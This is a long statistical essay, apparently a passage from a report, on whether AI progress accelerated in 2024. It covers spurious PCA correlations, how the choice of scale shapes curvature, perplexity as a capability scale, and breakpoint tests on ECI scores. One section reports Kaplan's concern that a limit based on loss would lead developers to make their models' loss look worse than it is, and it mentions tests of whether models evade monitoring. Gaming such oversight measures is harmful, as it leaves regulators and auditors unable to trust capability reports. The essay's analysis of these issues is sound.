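With four metrics and an R² of 0.95, PC1 explains (1 + 3 × 0.95) / 4, or 96%, of the variance. The other three components split the remaining 4% equally. PC1 is proportional to the average of the four metrics. Averaging cancels much of the noise but none of the trend, so the date accounts for 98.7% of PC1's variance.

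An R² of 0.95 is unremarkable for a quantity that grows exponentially. For example, if a quantity doubles every year for four years and its monthly values typically lie a quarter of a doubling (roughly 19%) above or below the trend, its R² on a log scale is 0.955. With the same noise, a quantity that grows faster has a higher R².

PC1's share proves little, because a series unrelated to AI can raise it. Adding a fifth column to the table, the age of a child born before the data begin, raises the share from 96.3% to 96.8%. Age rises in a straight line and has a correlation of 0.975 with each of the four metrics. PCA gives it a slightly larger weight than any of the AI metrics, so by the usual reading of PCA, the child's age would be the best single indicator of AI progress in the table.

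### A century of nonsense correlations

Statisticians have long known about this problem. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the death rate with the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the ordinary test of significance, the odds against such a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one. In a PCA of the two series, PC1 would account for 98% of the variance.

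Yule imagined an enthusiast who would explain the correlation between Church marriages and deaths by the progress of science, which weakened the Church and also saved lives. Calling PC1 "AI progress" because compute, time horizons and users all rose together relies on the same kind of reasoning. The explanation is more plausible for AI than for marriages and deaths because the AI metrics probably have common causes, not because they are correlated.

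The ordinary test failed because it assumes that each year's figure is independent of the last. The marriage figures fell almost continuously for years at a time, so 46 years of data contained far fewer than 46 independent observations. Yule also showed that two series can have a misleading correlation even if neither has a built-in trend. In a random walk, where each value is the previous value plus a random step, a short stretch tends to rise or fall overall. Two such stretches will often have a strong correlation, positive or negative, just because each rises or falls overall.

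Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often this happens. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each with 50 values, and tested every pair for a relationship at the 5% level. With a valid test, they would have found a relationship in about 5 of the 100 pairs, but they found one in about three-quarters of them.

### Waves that look like turning points

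PCA starts from correlations, so it inherits the problem. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, proved that when PCA is applied to many unrelated random walks, a few components absorb nearly all the variance. The share of component k approaches

6 / (π²k²)

which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. The standard statistical criteria for deciding how many components are real also go wrong, and indicate that the data contain a few common factors when they contain none.

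Principal component analysis can indicate common factors in unrelated series even when only some of them are random walks. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022) reports simulations of 100 unrelated series over 100 dates, half of them random walks and half pure noise. The first three components appeared to explain 38% of the variance, and a widely used criterion indicated at least two common factors in all 1,000 simulations.

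The later components are a particular danger for anyone looking for acceleration, because they have a regular shape. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived it while studying how a neural network's parameters move during training. Over n steps, component k of a high-dimensional random walk follows the curve

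cos(πkt / n)

PC1 is half a wave, moving smoothly from one extreme to the other. PC2 is a full wave that starts high, falls to its lowest point in the middle of the period and climbs back. Either can appear upside down, since the sign of a component is arbitrary.

AI metrics are more like random walks with a steady upward drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that PC1 then follows the drift, while the later components capture the random variation. PC2 still reverses direction near the middle of the period, because PCA makes it uncorrelated with the steadily rising PC1. In monthly data from January 2022 to December 2026, the reversal would come in mid-2024. An analyst could easily mistake it for a change in the pace of AI progress, perhaps due to the arrival of reasoning models, but its date depends only on when the data begin and end.

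Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, found similar waves in series that drift back only slowly towards their average. Their formulas describe large tables, and the waves are rougher with only a few series. A smooth wave is therefore a warning sign, but its absence doesn't prove that a component is real.

If each metric's noise is independent from month to month, as in the derivation above, the later components look like noise rather than waves. Real metrics probably fall between the two cases. For example, a company that is above its usual growth trend one month is likely to be above it the next month too.

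### What PC1 can show about acceleration

PC1 is a weighted average, so its slope is the weighted average of its components' slopes. PCA gives steadily rising metrics nearly equal weights, for the reasons above. An equally weighted index of four metrics therefore approximates PC1 well, and we can use it to calculate what happens when only some of the metrics speed up.

Suppose first that the analyst averages the logs without standardising them, and that all four metrics have been doubling once a year. One of them, say the number of users, then speeds up to five doublings a year while the other three continue as before. The slope of the index rises from 1 to (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2 doublings a year. AI progress as a whole would seem to have doubled its pace, even though only one metric sped up.

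A real acceleration in one metric can also be mostly lost in the index. If one metric's slope rises by 90%, as Epoch AI found for the ECI in 2024, and the other three stay steady, the index's slope rises by only 23%, to (1.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.225 times its earlier value. In general, if that metric's slope ratio is r, the index's slope ratio is 1 + (r − 1) / 4.

Standardising the metrics before PCA weakens the bend further. A metric that accelerates rises more than a steady one, so its standard deviation is larger and dividing by it shrinks the metric more. The table shows the index's slope ratio with and without standardising, for a four-year period with the breakpoint in the middle and no noise.

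| Change at the breakpoint | Slope ratio, plain logs | Slope ratio, standardised logs |
|---|---|---|
| One metric's slope rises fivefold | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| One metric's slope triples | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| One metric's slope rises by 90% | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| One metric's slope doubles and another's halves | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| All four slopes double | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the fourth row, one metric has sped up sharply and another has slowed down just as sharply, but the standardised index is perfectly straight, as it would be if neither had changed pace. In the second row, the slope ratio of 1.28 could come from one metric that tripled its pace or from four that each sped up by 28%. These would be very different developments in AI, and readers need the separate metrics to tell them apart.

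The share of variance explained by the first principal component (PC1) doesn't show whether progress accelerated. A metric that triples its pace halfway through the four years still has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line. If the other three metrics rise steadily, PC1 explains 98.9% of the variance, so a high share is compatible with a large acceleration in one metric, in all of them or in none.

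Combining series that accelerate at different times can also obscure when each one changed. Epoch AI dates the ECI's 2024 acceleration to April and a smaller one, of 40%, in METR's time horizons to October. An index that combined the two would show two slight accelerations, and a fit that allowed only one breakpoint would probably place it between them, when neither metric's growth rate had changed.

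### Removing the trend

To find out whether the metrics share anything besides a rise over time, the analyst has to remove that rise and see whether they still move together. The simplest way is to fit a straight line to each metric, subtract it, and apply PCA to the remainders. In the example with four metrics and an R² of 0.95, the remainders are pure noise, so PC1's share would fall from 96% to about a third. It would stay above a quarter because a finite sample of noise always contains some chance correlation.

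Subtracting a straight line from each metric works well if the metrics are straight lines plus independent noise. If they are random walks with drift, their random wandering remains after the subtraction. For many unrelated random walks, the same kind of calculation that gives PC1 61% of the variance gives it 15 / (4π²), or 38%, after a straight line is subtracted from each. PC1 then has the shape of a full wave, with a turn in the middle.

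A real acceleration produces almost the same shape. A metric that bends upward lies above its fitted straight line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle, so the remainder is roughly U-shaped. PC1 of the remainders would be a U if several metrics had sped up together, but it could also be a U, or an upside-down one, if they had only wandered independently, so the shape alone can't show which happened.

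### Using growth rates

Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare the PCA of the original series with a PCA of their changes from one period to the next. On a log scale, these changes are growth rates. A steady trend becomes a constant, which drops out when PCA subtracts the mean, and a random walk becomes independent steps.

When Granger and Newbold tested the changes in their random walks instead of the levels, the rate of false findings fell from 76% to 8%. They also describe a study that used the money supply and one other variable to explain British consumer spending from 1947 to 1962. The adjusted R², a measure of fit that allows for the number of variables, was 0.99 for the levels, which is almost perfect, and −0.03 for the changes, which indicates no fit.

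But Granger and Newbold did not consider using changes a universal solution, and it has two drawbacks for AI metrics. One is that noise can be larger than the growth being measured. A metric that doubles every year grows by only 0.083 doublings a month. If each monthly value has an independent error of 0.25 doublings, the change between two months has an error of 0.35 doublings, more than four times the growth. The monthly changes in metrics that truly move together could then have a correlation close to zero. Using changes over a full year reduces the noise relative to the growth, but successive values then overlap by eleven months, which brings back much of the original problem.

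The other drawback is that frontier capability rises in steps. In most months no new model takes the lead, so the change is zero, and a few release dates determine the correlation. Interpolating between releases would hide this problem without fixing it.

Hamilton and colleagues predict each series from its own past values and apply PCA to the prediction errors, so the analyst does not have to decide which series need differencing. When they predicted one month ahead, the standard criterion correctly found no common factor in any of their simulations of unrelated series, even with only 100 dates. Predicting two years ahead makes the method less sensitive to extreme months, but it then needed about 50 years of data to be reliable.

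AI researchers have far less data than that. For monthly series, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using the past 12 values, which means estimating 13 numbers per metric. A metric with four years of monthly figures has only 36 months with a full year of history before them, which gives fewer than three observations for each number estimated.

### Testing for a real common trend

Removing every trend can discard the relationship the analyst is looking for. Two metrics may both wander upward because one drives the other or because they share a cause. Economists call two series cointegrated if each wanders but some weighted combination of them stays stable. For example, log time horizon and log compute would be cointegrated if log time horizon always returned to a fixed multiple of log compute after a disturbance. *Co-integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) developed tests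 for this.

PCA can work well when there is a real common trend. In another simulation by Hamilton and colleagues, half of the 100 series followed one common random walk and the other half were noise. With 100 dates, PC1 of the original data explained 46% of the variance, close to the correct 50%, and the criterion always found exactly one factor. Onatski and Wang similarly show that a few strong common trends of this kind can outweigh the spurious waves. A large PC1 can therefore reflect a real common trend, but PCA also produces one when there is no such trend.

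Cointegration tests can mislead when metrics grow steadily. If one metric doubles twice a year and an unrelated one doubles once, the log of the first minus twice the log of the second has no trend. Any two straight lines plus noise have a stable combination like this, so finding one shows only that both lines were straight. A careful test therefore allows for a separate straight-line trend in each metric and checks whether the departures from those trends stay together. The analyst must then distinguish a straight line with persistent noise from a random walk with drift, and the two look much the same over four or five years. Onatski and Wang warn that tests on many series can also find cointegration that isn't there.

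Better evidence of a common cause may come from comparing models released at nearly the same time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025) argues that growth in compute causes growth in time horizons. It supports this by comparing models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds a roughly straight-line relationship between log training compute and log time horizon. A quantity that merely rises with time, such as a child's age, would hardly differ between models in the same family, so it could not produce this relationship.

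### Comparing with simulated trends

An analyst can also estimate what share of the variance PC1 would explain if the metrics shared only their growth. To do this, the analyst generates many artificial tables with the same number of metrics and dates, the same trends and the same month-to-month persistence, but with independent noise in every column. If PC1's share in the real data is no larger than in the artificial tables, it is not evidence of a common factor.

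The artificial tables must include the trends. Burnham's check on the ECI data used random tables without them, which is reasonable when the rows are models. For four metrics over 48 months, however, PC1 would explain only about a third of the variance in such tables. A real share of 96% would look overwhelming by comparison, even though we should expect that share from independent trends with an R² of 0.95.

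Onatski and Wang describe a comparison that the economist Harald Uhlig made in 2009. Other researchers had extracted common factors from 245 quarterly macroeconomic series. Uhlig generated artificial series that were about as persistent but independent of one another. The factors extracted from these series explained almost as much of their variance as the original factors did in the real data. The results were so similar that Uhlig first suspected a mistake in the code.

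The result of the comparison depends on how persistent the analyst makes the artificial series, and a short record shows only roughly how persistent the real ones are. Too little persistence in the artificial series makes the real PC1 look like stronger evidence of a common factor than it is, while too much can make a real common factor indistinguishable from a spurious one.

Short records limit all of these remedies. With 36 independent monthly observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to pass an ordinary test at the 5% level, so the test would miss many weak but real connections. Persistence makes matters much worse. According to a formula that Granger and Newbold take from the statistician Kendall, the variance of the correlation between two unrelated series is roughly

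(1 / T) · (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

where T is the number of observations and φ is the fraction of each month's deviation that carries over to the next, if it is the same for both series. With a φ of 0.9, the 36 months are worth fewer than 4 independent observations. With 4 independent observations, even a correlation of 0.94 would not pass the test.

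## Does acceleration depend on the scale chosen?

An index can curve upward in one unit and be straight in another, so any claim that AI progress has accelerated depends partly on what the vertical axis measures. Not every change of unit adds or removes a curve.

### How a change of scale makes a bend

Let f(t) be an index at time t, and let g be the rule that converts it to another scale, as a logarithm converts hours to log hours. On the new scale the index is g(f(t)) and its slope is g′(f)·f′. Differentiating again gives its curvature:

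(g∘f)″ = g″(f)·f′² + g′(f)·f″

A positive result means the line bends upward. The first term comes from the curvature of the conversion rule and would be there even if AI had improved at a constant pace. The second term is the index's original bend multiplied by the conversion rate between the two scales.

If the conversion is linear, g(x) = a + bx, then g″ is zero and g′ is always b. The conversion multiplies the slopes before and after a breakpoint by b, so their ratio doesn't change. If the conversion is nonlinear, the term containing g″ remains, and a straight line becomes a curve.

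The table shows a hypothetical series in which the time horizon doubles every six months. The score is the model's success rate on four-hour tasks, calculated from METR's logistic curve with β = 0.5.

| Year | Hours | Gain | log₂ of hours | Gain | Score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | – | −2 | – | 12% | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 27% | 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 23 |
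| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 73% | 23 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady in log hours, and accelerates and then slows when measured by the score. Because f″ is zero on the log scale, the curvature on the other two scales comes from the conversion. For a score p, the formula gives a curvature of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so the score accelerates below 50% and slows above it.

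Any series that only rises can be turned into a straight line by changing its scale. For example, an analyst could replace each score with the date the frontier reached it, and the frontier's score would then rise by exactly one year per year.

The choice of scale is less likely to hide a sudden change of pace. Suppose that after year 2 the horizon starts to double every three months, going from 4 hours to 64 in a year. That year's gain is 20 times the previous year's in hours, 2 times in log hours and 1.65 times in the score. For the months just before and after the change, the ratios are 2.4, 2.0 and 2.0. They are closer together because any smooth conversion between scales is nearly linear over a short range. Real frontier data are too sparse and noisy to compare single months, so analysts average over a year or more, where the choice of scale matters again.

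### Four shapes on a log scale

The next table shows four ways in which a one-hour time horizon could grow. All four reach two hours after a year.

| Shape on a log scale | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 32 h | Always 12 months |
| One change of slope | 4 h | 16 h | 64 h | 256 h | 12 months, then 6 |
| Steady upward curve | 5.7 h | 23 h | 128 h | 1,024 h | Keeps shrinking but never reaches zero |
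| Hyperbolic curve | 4.9 h | 17 h | 148 h | Infinite | Each a fifth shorter than the last |

A straight line means steady exponential growth, and a single increase in slope means the growth rate rose once and then held steady. Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier since September 2024 as linear, which would fit the second pattern if the frontier followed a slower linear trend before then.

The steady upward curve follows x = x₀ · 2^(bt + ct²), with b = 0.75 and c = 0.25. Its growth rate keeps rising, but the horizon is finite on every date. The hyperbolic curve follows x = x₀ · (D / (D − t))^k, where D is the date at which the horizon reaches infinity. With D = 5 years and k = 3.1, each doubling takes a fifth of the remaining time, so the first three take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months, and infinitely many fit into five years.

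No computer can do an infinite amount of work, so a hyperbolic trend in most quantities must break down before D. The time horizon is an exception. If a model completed more than half of the tasks at every length, its success rate would never fall to 50%, so its horizon would have no finite value even though the model would still make mistakes.

After two years the four horizons lie between 4 and 5.7 hours, a range well within the margin of error of METR's estimates for a single strong model. By year 5 they are very far apart. The shape of the curve matters most for forecasts, but early data provide little evidence about it.

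### Is there a right scale for capability?

Some critics argue that there is no good scale for measuring general capability. To say that progress sped up, we need an interval scale, on which equal steps represent equal amounts of the thing measured, as they do on a thermometer. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. If we know only the order of the models, "faster progress" has no definite meaning.

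*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, makes the point about intelligence in general. It cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who defended intelligence tests in 1923 by defining intelligence as whatever the tests test. His definition let psychologists score the tests but left open what the scores measured.

On the ECI, as with IQ, the choice of curve determines which steps count as equal. In the classical method, psychologists rank people by their test results and then assign IQs so that the ranks fit a bell curve. By that definition, the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145. The ECI uses a logistic curve instead. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, this makes a rise from 50% to 73% equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. A straight line would make the second rise smaller, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line predicted hidden scores about as well.

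The method also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, though it can be shifted or stretched. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. In practice, a different reasonable curve would probably change the gaps between neighbouring models more than the long-term trend.

Time horizons have a real unit, but equal differences in hours are not obviously equal differences in ability. If they were, the step from GPT-5 (about 2.3 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours) would be more than four times as large as all the progress in AI up to GPT-5, and few people would describe it that way.

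Measuring time horizons in log hours gives a more believable picture, perhaps because of how long people take on tasks. The time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, and a less able person tends to take a constant multiple of an expert's time. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons, and that growth would partly reflect how human working times increase with difficulty.

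The critics suspect that a single measurement artefact explains why both the ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in 2024. METR's task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the longer tasks may separate models more sharply. For example, if a model must complete ten steps without a failure, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look like acceleration once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

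The ECI may also have changed what it measures partway through. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that developers were training reasoning models for. If the newer tests give those skills more weight in the index, it will show an acceleration in general capability when only some abilities sped up. The two indices would then agree because both began to rely on reasoning tests at about the time reasoning models arrived.

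This explanation is plausible but unproven. The timing also fits the possibility that reasoning models were a real advance in general ability, in which case researchers would have needed harder reasoning tests anyway.

### How far the replies go

Epoch AI agrees that absolute slopes on the ECI are meaningless and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, but it holds that relative changes in slope show faster or slower progress. Linear changes of unit do leave relative changes in slope intact. For a nonlinear change to cancel the 90% acceleration of 2024, a point gained after the break would have to represent only 53% as much capability as a point gained before it. A gentle curve in the scale would not produce such an abrupt change, but a mismatch between old and new benchmarks could, so Epoch AI's reply does not rule out an artefact.

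The ECI's agreement with METR's time horizon gives only limited support for its scale. When the index launched, about 5 points matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. But if the match held along the whole scale, both measures should have sped up by the same percentage in 2024, and Epoch AI found accelerations of 90% for the ECI and 40% for the time horizon. Noise may explain some of the difference. The match is also hard to check for recent models. Going from GPT-5's 150 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 would imply a horizon of about 64 hours, far above what METR's January 2026 tasks could measure. Even if the two measures did agree, they could share the same flaw.

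Researchers can also use training compute as the scale for capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Researchers can then express an improvement in methods as the extra compute that would have had the same effect, which gives it a real unit.

However, this measures the resources a gain would have required, not its size. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has equated a model's intelligence with roughly the log of the resources used to train and run it. Under that definition, steady exponential growth in resources would produce steady progress by assumption. Capability is also only loosely related to training compute. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.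 That is less than three times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a far weaker model from 2024.

Human time is the most useful anchor for a scale, because employers know what a week of work is. It can be measured in hours or log hours, and there is reason to use hours when estimating how much labour AI could replace and logs when studying underlying skill. Evidence can settle whether the length of software tasks that AI can finish is doubling faster than before, but the claim that general capability is accelerating has no definite meaning until a scale is chosen.

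### Prediction loss as a rival scale

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a scale that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e^loss. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

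OpenAI measures its models' loss, or log-perplexity, on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When it reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve major open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", to be used alongside other evaluations.

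On this scale the acceleration comes at a different time. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The ECI rose a great deal over those three years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no comparable speed-up in the ECI. Pachocki attributes most of the steep fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

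Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know how high that floor is. Its height affects how two improvements compare. The table gives the share of avoidable loss (the part above the floor) that each step removes.

| Assumed floor | From 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 44% |
| 0.65 | 58% | 64% |

The second step is much smaller than the first if the floor is zero, but larger if the floor is 0.65. Pachocki likewise expects that, near the floor, smaller drops in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence.

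Comparing companies is harder still, because developers split text into tokens differently. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so two models can predict the same text equally well but have different losses per token. Microsoft avoided the problem by testing its MAI-2 base model with OpenAI's data and tokens, and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text for other companies. thezvi notes a concern that even the figures for OpenAI's own series may not account for a change of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

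In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table shows some of the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Each company measures loss on its own data, so the losses are comparable only within a company.

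| Company | Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
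| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Hours and log hours always put models in the same order, but loss and the AECI do not. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the AECI. Loss and the AECI measure different things, so no conversion rule g, however curved, could turn one into the other. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan thinks loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

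Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a model's loss does not capture. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the pace of the open frontier. The result was similar for loss on code and loss on web text, which makes OpenAI's use of code less worrying. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading closed models. Developers might also improve the later stages of training faster if a limit on loss left them no other way to make progress.

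A limit would also give developers a reason to make the loss look worse than it is. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, they could change the learning rate late in training or add other training goals, with little harm to the finished product. To lower an ECI score, they would have to make the product worse or engage in deliberate deception, which auditors could more easily detect. Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

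## Did AI progress speed up in 2024, and how can a bend be told from noise?

The ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024. This is the best-documented change of pace in AI so far, but the evidence comes from a small number of frontier models. A few points scattered around a straight line often look bent. Analysts have tested whether the bend is real by searching for a breakpoint, simulating progress without one, and checking which trend lines predict later models' results.

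### Finding the breakpoint

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record when they came out, and the test uses only those 17. It fits this formula:

ECI = a + b · t + d · max(0, t − c)

Here t is the release date and c is the breakpoint. The last term, which statisticians call a hinge, is zero before c, so the slope there is b. After c the slope is b + d, and the two lines always meet at c.

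The test has four steps:

1. Choose 5,000 candidate dates for c. Epoch AI left out the first and last tenth of the dates, where one of the lines would have almost no data.
2. For each candidate, find the values of a, b and d that bring the lines closest to the points.
3. Add up the squared distances between the lines and the points.
4. Keep the candidate with the smallest total.

The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. To see how much this result depended on particular models, Epoch AI also used a bootstrap. It repeated the whole test on new datasets drawn at random from the original models, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all.

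| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI rounds the ratio of 1.85 to a 90% acceleration. The date is much less certain than it looks, because its interval covers 17 months.

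The slope before the break is the weakest part of the result, because only six models determine it. Four of them came out within 14 weeks, from December 2021 to March 2022, and raised the record from 104 to 119. The record then rose by only 8 points in almost two years, up to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so a straight line fits this period poorly. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-3.5, for example, scores 119 with an interval from 104 to 122.

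The speed-up appears with or without these early models, but it is smaller when they are included. Ho and colleagues found a slope ratio of 1.95 when they ran a similar test on data from 2023 onwards, and about 1.7 when they added the earlier models.

### Comparing one line with two

Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one straight line, because a straight line is the special case in which d is zero. A better fit is therefore not enough to show that a break is real. Two common measures, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), add a penalty for each number that the analyst estimates from the data:

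AIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS / n) + k · ln(n)

In both, n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared distances from step 3, and k is the number of estimated parameters. A lower value is better. A single line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. Two joined lines have four, because they add a second slope and the date of the break.

| Trend | k | n · ln(RSS / n) | AIC | BIC |
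|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 44.8 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The break lowers the first term by 9.2, as the typical distance between a model's score and the trend falls from 3.7 to 2.8 points. The AIC penalty for the two extra parameters is 4, so the two-line fit is still better by 5.2. The BIC penalty is larger (about 5.7, because ln 17 is 2.83), which reduces the advantage to 3.4.

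Raising e to half of each difference converts it into odds. The evidence favours the break by 13.5 to 1 on the AIC and by 5.7 to 1 on the BIC. At the BIC's odds, someone who had thought a break and a straight line equally likely would now give the break a probability of 85%. In Epoch AI's 2,000 resampled datasets, two lines scored better than one 90% of the time on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC.

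### Why searching for the date matters

Those odds are harder to trust because April 2024 wasn't chosen in advance. A computer tried 5,000 dates and kept the one that made the bend look strongest. Even when the true trend is straight, noise will make it seem to bend at some date.

When 17 evenly spaced points follow a straight line with independent random noise, adding a bend at a date chosen beforehand improves the fit as much as Epoch AI's bend did in about 0.7% of cases. If the analyst can search the middle 80% of the period for the best date, the figure rises to as much as 4%. The increase is far smaller than 5,000-fold because neighbouring dates give almost identical lines, so the search amounts to only a few separate attempts.

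A break as strong as the one Epoch AI found would therefore still be unusual in straight-line data, but about six times as likely as it would seem if we ignored the search.

According to *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025), the AIC penalty for estimating the date of a break should be 2, the same as for any other parameter, if the lines meet at the break, but 6 if the trend may jump there. Epoch AI's lines meet, so its penalty of 2 follows this rule. A penalty of 6 would reduce the odds in favour of the break from 13.5 to 1.8.

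*The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), a review of methods for finding sudden changes in an average, reports that the AIC tends to find too many changes, often by a wide margin. Finding a change of slope is not quite the same problem, but this result is a reason to prefer the BIC's more cautious odds.

Frontier scores also violate the assumption that noise is independent. When one model is far ahead of the trend, no other model can set a record until the field catches up. GPT-4 led for almost a year after March 2023, which left a flat stretch just before the estimated break. A single early success followed by ordinary progress could produce part of the bend.

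### False alarms in simulated data

Another way to judge a test is to run it on artificial data for which the right answer is known. Ho and colleagues simulated AI models whose true capability rose linearly, at about the pace of real models, until a chosen date and then faster. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, and each model was tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted a breakpoint to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded 2.

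The test usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detection time depended surprisingly little on the size of the acceleration and much more on noise. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

Quick detection came with many false alarms. When the true pace never changed, the test still indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and on how long the researchers observed the models.

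A bend is hard to detect both quickly and reliably because a slope measured over a short period is very imprecise. If models come out at a steady rate, the error in a fitted slope is proportional to 1 / T^1.5, where T is the length of the period, so a slope measured over six months is eight times as uncertain as one measured over two years.

A false alarm rate of 38% also limits how much an alarm should change anyone's mind. If you think there is a 20% chance that the pace has recently doubled, and the test then reports an acceleration, that probability rises only to 40%, even if the test never misses a real acceleration. With the lowest false alarm rate, 14%, it would rise to 64%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

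They also ran it on the real data from 2023 onwards. The frontier rose by 0.352 units per year before April 2024 and by 0.689 per year afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 falls just short of their threshold, so by their own rule the test did not detect an acceleration. Any such threshold is arbitrary, since a ratio of 2.01 would have passed on nearly the same evidence.

The close match with Epoch AI's result adds little evidence, because both analyses use Epoch AI's benchmark data and almost the same test. But by late 2025 there were about 20 months of data after the 2024 break, so the steeper slope is harder to explain by chance than a newly detected change would be.

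### Predicting later models

Cross-validation measures how well a trend predicts data held back from the fitting, whereas AIC and BIC are based on how well it fits data the analyst has already used. Epoch AI used cross-validation in an April 2026 study to compare eight curves on each of four measures of capability.

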